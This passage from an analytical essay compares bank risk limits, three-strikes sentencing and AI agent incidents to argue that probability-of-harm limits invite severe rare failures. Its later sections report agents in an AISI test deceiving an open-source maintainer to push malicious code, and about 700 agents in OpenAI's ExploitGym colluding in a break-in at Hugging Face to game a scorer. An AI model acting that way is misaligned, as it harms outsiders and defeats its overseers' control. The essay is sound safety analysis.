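The rule for loans and bonds outside the trading portfolio was simpler. A bank needed capital of at least 8 per cent of its assets, after weighting each asset for risk. *Manufacturing Tail Risk* (Acharya, Cooley and colleagues, 2010) gives the weights as 50 per cent for mortgages and 20 per cent for securities with the top credit rating, AAA. A bank therefore needed 4 dollars of capital for 100 dollars of mortgages, but only 1.60 dollars for 100 dollars of AAA securities made from mortgages.

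### How UBS came to hold $50 billion of very rare losses

UBS lost more on securities of this kind than on anything else. It published an account of the losses in April 2008, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's conclusions after a separate investigation.

UBS's traders bought bonds backed by American home loans, many of them to borrowers with poor credit records, and pooled the bonds into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. The lowest layer of a CDO takes the first losses, and the top layer, called super senior, loses money only after the layers below it have lost everything. UBS sold the lower layers to investors. It kept the super senior layer because its interest rate was too low to attract many buyers.

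UBS itself could accept a low return because its excellent credit rating let it borrow cheaply, and it passed the money on to all its businesses on the same favourable terms. The traders earned the small difference between the interest on the securities and the cost of the loan, so they needed enormous holdings to make a large profit. Acharya and colleagues, drawing on the bank's account, report that the holdings grew from less than $5 billion in February 2006 to $50 billion by September 2007.

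The traders then bought protection against the remaining risk, which they believed was minimal. Some contracts insured a single layer of a CDO. Others covered a larger group of positions, but only for the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses.

Once the positions were hedged, the bank regarded them as "VaR neutral", and they no longer appeared in its main risk reports. Senior managers saw only net figures, in which a position with 2 per cent protection looked the same as one with full protection. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of their holdings. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission notes that the regulatory capital for these positions was also small, because the VaR model relied on their credit ratings.

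A contract that pays for the first few per cent of losses covers moderate falls in price but not extreme ones, much like the plan Basak and Shapiro's investor chooses. If the limited contracts had covered the whole $50 billion, they would have paid at most $2 billion. By the middle of 2008, UBS had written down the super senior securities by about $21.7 billion, or 43 per cent of their face value. That was half of its total write-downs of $42.8 billion.

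For comparison, the highest ten-day VaR that Begley and colleagues calculate from the bank's reports between 2002 and 2013 is $1.4 billion. The write-downs built up over many months, so they alone don't contradict a ten-day figure. But anyone who used VaR to estimate how much the bank could lose would have been wrong by a factor of 15.

The bank's internal auditors had warned a risk committee that the lower layers of a CDO could disappear quickly in a falling market, leaving the top layer unprotected. The committee ordered a study, which arrived after the crisis had begun. Harsher stress tests might also have shown the danger, but the bank had rejected the necessary assumptions as unrealistic. As late as May 2007, managers in the fixed-income business were planning for growth that would have needed much higher VaR limits.

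### Whether the traders knew

A bank can suffer a loss like this because it chose positions whose losses were too rare to affect its VaR, because its model was wrong about how rare those losses were, or because it knew the risk and understated it in its reports. In the UBS case, there is clear evidence of a bad model, some evidence that the bank chose such positions, and very little evidence of false reporting.

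Begley and colleagues count 25 exceptions at UBS in its worst quarter between 2002 and 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct model would produce fewer than one exception on average. UBS was supposed to exceed its loss threshold on 1 per cent of days, but exceeded it on about 40 per cent. UBS therefore went far over its allowance that quarter, whereas an optimizer that fills its allowance with the worst cases stays within it.

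Sources disagree about whether the traders deliberately chose risks that the bank's risk system missed. Acharya and colleagues write that the traders noticed that the system treated the securities as almost riskless even though they paid a premium, and kept them for that reason. Their bonuses depended on immediate profits, with no deduction for risk. Lanka Business Online reported that the bank admitted its pay system gave staff "insufficient incentives" to protect its long-term interests. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, however, found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a higher bonus, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The traders kept adding to the holdings in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that they believed what they were telling their superiors.

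Selection can happen without anyone knowing about the danger. Traders who look for the most profit per unit of measured risk will end up with positions whose risk the measure misses, whether because of how VaR is defined or because of an error in the data. The same thing happened in Kim and Jang's intensive-care simulation. The bad model and the selection are therefore hard to separate at UBS, because the model's error made these securities attractive.

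### The same pattern at other banks

Other institutions took similar positions to UBS. Citigroup had accumulated over $55 billion of AAA-rated CDOs by late summer 2007. Acharya and colleagues report that banks, securities dealers and the two government-sponsored mortgage companies held a total of $789 billion of AAA securities backed by riskier mortgages, about half of all such securities.

Other banks used conduits, separate companies that bought the loans with short-term borrowing. The bank guaranteed the conduit's debts, so it still carried the risk. But because each guarantee ran for less than a year, the Basel rules required almost no capital for it, and the bank could support about ten times as many loans with the same capital. Under the contracts, outside investors bore only 4.3 per cent of the losses in the crisis.

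Acharya and colleagues call this "manufacturing tail risk". They argue that the banks would have survived if they had merely sold bad loans to gullible investors, because the investors would have taken the losses. But the banks kept the part that would fail only in an economic catastrophe. At the peak of the housing boom in June 2006, the AAA layers of CDOs made from risky mortgages paid twice the premium on the debt of a typical AAA-rated company, and banks needed little capital to hold them. In the terms of the ranking rule, these layers offered a high gain while using very little of the allowance.

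The argument is persuasive about what the banks held but less persuasive about why they held it. Deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue also encourage banks to prefer rare, enormous losses, because somebody else pays for most of them. Bonuses paid before the losses arrive have the same effect on traders. Acharya and colleagues regard these incentives as part of the cause, but they don't compare these banks with similar ones that had the same incentives and a better measure of risk. The pattern is therefore consistent with banks selecting such losses under a rule that ignores severity, but we can't tell from it how much the rule contributed.

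Selection makes failures worse when gain and severity rise together, and the evidence that they do is better in banking. In *Judging Banks' Risk by the Profits They Report*, Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam (2023) compared American banks in three crises: the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the mortgage crisis of 2007–2010, and the regional bank failures of 2023. They measured each bank's return on equity a year before the crisis, then its average share return on the crisis's worst days, when an index of bank shares fell by more than it had on 95 per cent of past days.

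Banks that had been more profitable did worse on the bad days, with a return on equity one standard deviation higher going with share returns about 0.30 standard deviations lower. Part of this came from heavier borrowing, which magnifies both profits and losses, but much of the effect remained after allowing for it. The regulators' own measure, risk-weighted assets, did little to predict these losses once the comparison included profits. Meiselman and colleagues later added the 2023 crisis, which happened after they had finished their first draft, and their idea held there too.

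Riskier investments would pay more in good times even without capital rules, so the correlation isn't evidence that the rules caused anything. It does show that a bank that looked for profit and ignored everything beyond the 1 per cent point would tend to end up with the larger disasters. But the correlation is only 0.30, and many profitable banks did fine.

### Banks that reported too little risk

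Begley and colleagues looked for false reporting directly. They collected the VaR figures and exceptions of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 497 quarterly reports between 2002 and 2013. Their test uses the fact that a riskier portfolio should have a higher VaR but not more exceptions. If the reports are honest and the models good, every bank should have an exception on 1 per cent of days, or about 0.63 per quarter.

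The average was 0.54, so over the twelve years as a whole the banks met the standard. But the exceptions were bunched together:

| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

The failures came when the whole financial system was in trouble and each one did the most damage to everybody else, which a limit on an average allows. The quiet years fit the theory less well, because an optimizer would use its whole allowance and the banks used about a seventh of theirs before 2007. Calm markets may explain this, or the banks may have kept a margin to avoid the extra scrutiny.

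Banks gain most from reporting low risk when they are short of capital, because they would otherwise have to raise more capital at a bad time. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself at different times, allowing for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank was reporting a VaR about 20 per cent too low. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

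A bank caught unprepared by the crisis would lose capital and have a failing model at the same time, even without any dishonesty. To separate this from deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues used the jump in scrutiny at the fifth exception in a year. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters has a reason to be careful, because it can expect to stay below the threshold. With four, it can expect to cross the threshold anyway, so it has less to lose by underreporting its risk. The quality of its model is unlikely to differ much between the two cases.

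Banks past the threshold averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for the other banks. Among banks with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50. Schmid and colleagues' controller also took more risk once it had failed.

In this test, however, only 24 of the 445 observations lie just beyond the threshold, and a bank with a bad model would have more exceptions both before and after. The result therefore supports the charge of under-reporting but does not prove it. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk depends on modelling choices such as the type of simulation and the length of the data history, and that banks with little capital choose less conservative methods. This is a plausible way for a bank to under-report risk without breaking the rules or stating anything false.

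The study counts exceptions but does not measure their size, so it cannot show whether losses beyond VaR became larger. Under-reporting is also a different fault from selection. It breaks the 1 per cent standard, and better supervision could stop it, whereas a bank that selects rare disasters can report honestly and pass every check until one occurs.

### The change to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee proposed in 2012 to replace VaR with expected shortfall (CVaR) in the rules for market-risk capital, mainly because VaR doesn't capture the size of losses in the tail. The final standard, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, applies expected shortfall to the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. For a normal distribution, this expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the old 1 per cent VaR at 2.33, so a portfolio with roughly normal losses needs about as much capital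 as before.

Replacing VaR with expected shortfall reverses the risk ranking of the two positions described earlier. The position that rarely loses 1 billion had a VaR of zero but has an expected shortfall of about 199 million, compared with about 16 million for the position that more often loses 20 million.

Expected shortfall would probably not have saved UBS, though. A model that contains no collapse in the price of AAA securities will give a small average for the worst 2.5 per cent too. Other parts of the new standard deal with that problem more directly. Banks must calibrate their models to a period of severe stress, and they may no longer use their own models at all for repackaged loans such as CDOs, for which the regulator sets the charge. Supervisors also still test models by counting VaR exceptions, partly because an average of rare losses is much harder to check against experience.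 (Armstrong and Brigo's proofs that some traders can evade an expected-shortfall limit are a further reason not to rely on it alone.)

Regulators have been slow to adopt the new standard. Canada and Japan were applying it by 2024. In 2025 the European Union postponed its version to January 2027, and British regulators proposed to delay the part on banks' own models until January 2028. On that timetable, European and British banks with approved models still calculate this capital from VaR in late 2026. American regulators proposed the change in 2023 but had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

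### Offenders who face the same penalty for every crime

Suppose a criminal offender expects the same penalty λ for every offence. The offender then commits an offence when the gain exceeds λ, whatever harm it does, and an optimizer under a chance constraint behaves the same way. The economist George Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing 5 dollars might as well steal 5,000. A uniform penalty lacks what Stigler called marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement that comes from punishing a worse crime more heavily.

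In 1994, California removed much of the extra deterrent against more serious crimes for some offenders. Under its three-strikes law, a person with two previous convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life in prison for any further felony, including some thefts. In *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, Radha Iyengar (2008) used criminal records to compare offenders who faced longer sentences because of past convictions with offenders who did not. She estimated that the law reduced offending by 20 per cent among people with one strike and 28 per cent among people with two. She also estimated that it raised the probability of committing a violent crime by 9 percentage points among people with two strikes.

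If that figure is the share of violent crimes among the offences still committed, the law could have reduced violence overall. With 28 per cent fewer offences and a violent share 9 points higher, the number of violent crimes rises only if that share was originally below about 23 per cent. A limit on the probability of harm can similarly lead to fewer but, on average, worse failures.

Iyengar's result doesn't prove that anyone switched from theft to robbery, because the violent share would also rise if the law deterred thieves more than robbers. This distinction matters less for the ranking rule, since a uniform penalty is supposed to remove the least rewarding offences first. In practice the penalty wasn't uniform, because prosecutors and judges could disregard earlier strikes. The evidence is stronger for the fall in offending than for the shift towards violence. Helland and Tabarrok (2007),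 in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, used a different comparison and found that the law cut felony arrests among people with two strikes by 17 to 20 per cent.

### How far an AI resembles a bank or a burglar

The traders at UBS were looking for profit under a measure that left out the worst losses. They were not trying to cause a disaster, and as far as the investigators could tell, they didn't know they were preparing one. An AI that maximizes reward under a limit on the probability of harm can end up in a similar position for the same reason, so the case makes the mechanism more believable for systems with no hostile aims.

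The size of the effect in banks and offenders can't be assumed to hold for AI. Bankers and offenders usually have something to lose by doing harm, so an AI whose reward leaves harm out might select its actions more ruthlessly than they do. But the banks had creditors and governments to absorb their losses. An AI would have a comparable advantage only if it received its reward before the harm occurred, or if the reward didn't depend on the harm.

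Speed could also matter. UBS took about a year and a half to build its holdings, and during that time auditors raised concerns and some competitors reduced their exposure to American housing. An automated system might find and use a similar gap before anyone looked at it.

The record on false reporting applies to AI only if the AI can influence the evidence for its own certificate, for example by supplying the data for the world model. A regulator could then check the certificate by counting failures, as banking supervisors do. This works fairly quickly when the permitted rate is 1 per cent a day, since a bank whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should will have about five exceptions a year instead of two or three. But if the permitted probability of harm is one in a million per day, a system that fails ten times as often as its certificate allows will run for about 270 years on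 average before its first failure.

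## How severe the rare failures of real AI systems have been

AI systems already in use fail far more often than once in 270 years, so there is a record of the harm their failures cause. However, none of the systems described below operated under a verified limit on the probability of harm, so their failures can't show how an optimizer uses the probability of harm it is allowed. They can only test the argument's two premises that failures differ greatly in severity and that they aren't random draws from the situations a system encounters.

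Such a limit would have been hard to set for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to act on their own. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that, to calculate the probability that a system will work without failure, engineers need a clear definition of failure, a distribution of the demands on the system, and a stated range of operating conditions. Agents currently have none of these. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing. A probability guarantee would need a world model and safety specification that fill these gaps.

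### A severity score for agents

Rabanser and colleagues treat the consequences of failure as a separate dimension of reliability. In one of their examples, two agents that manage files have the same accuracy, each completing 80 per cent of its tasks. One fails by putting files in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes deletes shared documents permanently.

They measure safety with two numbers. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. The harm score covers only the other tasks:

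$$S_{\text{harm}} = 1 - E[w \mid \text{violation}].$$

Here w is the weight of the worst violation in a task, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A higher harm score therefore means milder violations. The combined safety score is 1 minus the expected harm, which is the probability of a violation times its average weight.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its most detailed safety results come from τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Each agent attempted each of 26 tasks five times, and another language model searched the transcripts for violations such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

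Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results table from the same team, lists 13 agents. These five cover the range:

| Tasks with a violation | Average weight of a violation | Expected severity per task |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 18% | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 8% | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 3% | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.005 |

The most compliant agent broke rules about 30 times less often than the least compliant one, but its violations were nearly as serious on average. Its expected severity was therefore lower almost entirely because it broke rules less often. Across all 13 agents, how often an agent broke rules had no clear relationship to how serious its violations were.

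The figures for the best agents rest on very few cases, since 1 per cent of 130 runs is one or two violations. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, which doesn't fit this table well, because no agent's average weight is below 0.5, the value for a medium violation. The other benchmark, which tests general research tasks, may have produced milder violations.

The scale also hides most of the variation in severity. The judging model rates each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert the rating to one of the three weights. Exposing personal data normally gets 0.5, and destroying data gets 1. The worst failure therefore counts only four times as much as a minor wrong output, so average severity cannot differ by more than fourfold between agents.

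Real incidents cover a wider range. Rabanser and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A newspaper columnist described the purchase as a dozen eggs for $31. They also mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live company database despite instructions not to. But people report incidents like these because they are striking, and nobody has counted the uneventful tasks, so the reports are weak evidence of how common each kind of incident is.

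The same project has evidence that agents' failures aren't spread evenly over tasks. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its five attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2,$$

which is 1 when all five attempts have the same outcome. The highest-ranked agent in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* succeeds 74.6 per cent of the time. If it had that same chance of success on every task, its average consistency would be about 0.39. Its actual score is 0.83, so it mostly fails on the same tasks again and again. This is probably because some tasks are harder than others, and it doesn't show that the agent gains anything by failing. But it does mean that an overall failure rate is a poor guide to any particular task.

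### Nineteen actions in ten test runs

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

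| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The overall rate of 8 per cent doesn't describe any of these models well, and it doesn't show how much the actions differed in severity. In one of the milder cases, an agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and left behind accounts and materials for them to use. In one of the most severe, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve it.

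AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents, and that most were part of one agent's sustained activity. A long campaign of deception therefore counts as a single failure if we count runs, as it would under a probability limit for a whole run. Counting actions gives it more weight, but only because it had many steps.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. The actual severity of nearly all 19 cases was therefore close to zero, but their potential severity was much higher. If the maintainer had approved the code, the damage would have depended on what it did and how many people installed it. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

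The number of harm events depends on how the term is defined. AISI knows of no actual harm in the 122 runs, but 10 of them involved unsanctioned action against outsiders. Neither count measures how bad the worst attempt could have been, and nobody can calculate a selection factor from the 19 actions without knowing their severities.

Even the frequency of the most serious behaviour is very uncertain. One case in 122 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.02 to 4.5 per cent. But the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. A mild action in one run could therefore make a serious one more likely in another. Buhl and colleagues' safety case has to rule out this kind of coordination between runs.

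Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered two sets of tests, one of them AISI's, in which models tried to compromise other organizations' systems and sometimes succeeded.

AISI attributes this behaviour to the agents trying to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This fits the ranking rule, because an agent that expects no reward for staying within the rules has the most to gain by breaking them. But the mistake doesn't explain every case, since some agents went beyond the test even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

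The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and doesn't yet know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incident shows that severe and mild failures can occur in the same test, but not how often either would occur in ordinary use.

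### The break-in at Hugging Face

A larger incident earlier that month provides better evidence about why agents fail. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate, and many took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

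After reading the reasoning of the agents that broke in, METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could find a general way to make it give them a pass. OpenAI's early account, as summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

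The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that an unintended flaw in the benchmark had made impossible. Cheating saves some effort on a solvable task, but it is the only way to pass an impossible one, so the conditional gain there is the whole reward. The misconduct therefore began roughly where the ranking rule would predict.

The agents believed the scorer checked whether they had the right answer and whether they had obtained it by the intended method. They didn't think they would be scored on harm to Hugging Face. An agent that cared only about those two checks therefore had no reason to prefer a harmless way of cheating to a break-in.

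The second check probably didn't exist. METR believes that OpenAI had never implemented it and that the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out, so the break-in was unnecessary even for cheating. The agents were following the reward they expected, which differed from the reward they would have received. A designer who tried to predict failures from the actual scoring rule would have missed this one.

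Some of the agents' behaviour fits the ranking rule less well. METR reports that some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. An agent pursuing only its own score wouldn't do that. They may have been pursuing a shared goal of beating the scorer, or may have expected to benefit later from what the group learned.

The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from the reasoning they wrote down as they worked, which may not reflect everything that influenced them. The investigators had so much of this reasoning to analyze that they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, apart from the exceptions noted in the report.

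The incident also shows how much a failure rate depends on what is counted. The 700 agents that joined the attack were part of one large failure, since agents that failed independently would be unlikely to choose the same target at the same time. Yet the failure rate per agent was modest. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if that means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5 per cent of them joined. A limit on each agent's probability of failure would do little to prevent an event like this unless something also kept the agents from working together.

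Better records would make it easier to study severity and motive. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including what drove the agents and how their training contributed.

### Driverless cars

Miles driven are a reliable measure of how much activity produced the failures of driverless cars, and the tests of agents lack such a measure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, then checks that judgement against the crash record.

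Waymo compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's injury crashes were rarer and milder than those of human drivers. Its figures imply that about 3 of its 182 injury crashes were serious, or 1.6 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for human drivers. The true human share may be somewhat higher, because Waymo increases the human figure for all injury crashes to allow for unreported ones but doesn't do this for serious crashes.

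We would see the opposite if a system saved its failures for the worst cases. But this isn't strong evidence against the argument, because a driverless taxi gains little from a serious crash. The crash ends the trip, damages the car and may lead to the company losing its permission to operate. Gain therefore falls as severity rises, as it did for the warehouse robot, so the ranking rule would predict mild failures. The people who build the cars also care about serious injuries, whereas the optimizer in the argument ignores them.

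The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo publishes it voluntarily about its own cars, though the comparison relies on crash reports that federal rules require. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but says that no perfect comparison exists. Because the reported rate is based on only three serious crashes, the true rate could be a fifth of it or almost three times as high. Even the higher figure would be far below the human rate.

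The most severe category has no upper limit. It includes a disabling injury to one person and would also include a crash that killed a busload of people. If a type of disaster had never happened in 271 million miles, that record would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it happens less than once in about 90 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 90 million miles in less than six months.

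At the other end of the scale, most reported crashes are trivial. Waymo analysed collisions other than those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In 41 per cent of them, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour, which usually means a dent or a scratch. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study from the American road-safety institute IIHS, looked at 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and estimated that only 22 per cent were serious enough for a police report. If a guarantee limited the probability of a crash and defined a crash as any contact that causes damage, most of the crashes it covered would be scrapes.

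The technology also doesn't reduce every kind of crash equally. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of injury crashes for human drivers and almost half of Waymo's. Waymo counts crashes no matter who was at fault, so its figure includes any in which another driver ran into a Waymo from behind. The larger share therefore doesn't mean that the cars chose this kind of crash.

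Some failures have occurred near schools. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a Waymo that struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica. The car was travelling at about 17 miles an hour when it braked, and Waymo said it had slowed to about 6 when it hit the child, who reported only minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. The crash figures include this as one injury among many, although it could have been much worse if the car had braked slightly later.

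In 2025, US federal regulators also began investigating Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses. Drivers must normally stop for these buses because children may be crossing the road. A car that passes one without hitting anyone hasn't crashed, so the mistake doesn't appear in the comparison with human drivers.

Mistakes of this kind are unlikely to be random, because all the cars run similar software and may misjudge the same situation in the same way. Suppose one trip in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus. A fleet that drove past every one would still make no such mistake on 99.99 per cent of trips. To notice the problem, a regulator would have to count encounters with school buses separately and record how the cars behaved even when nobody was hurt.
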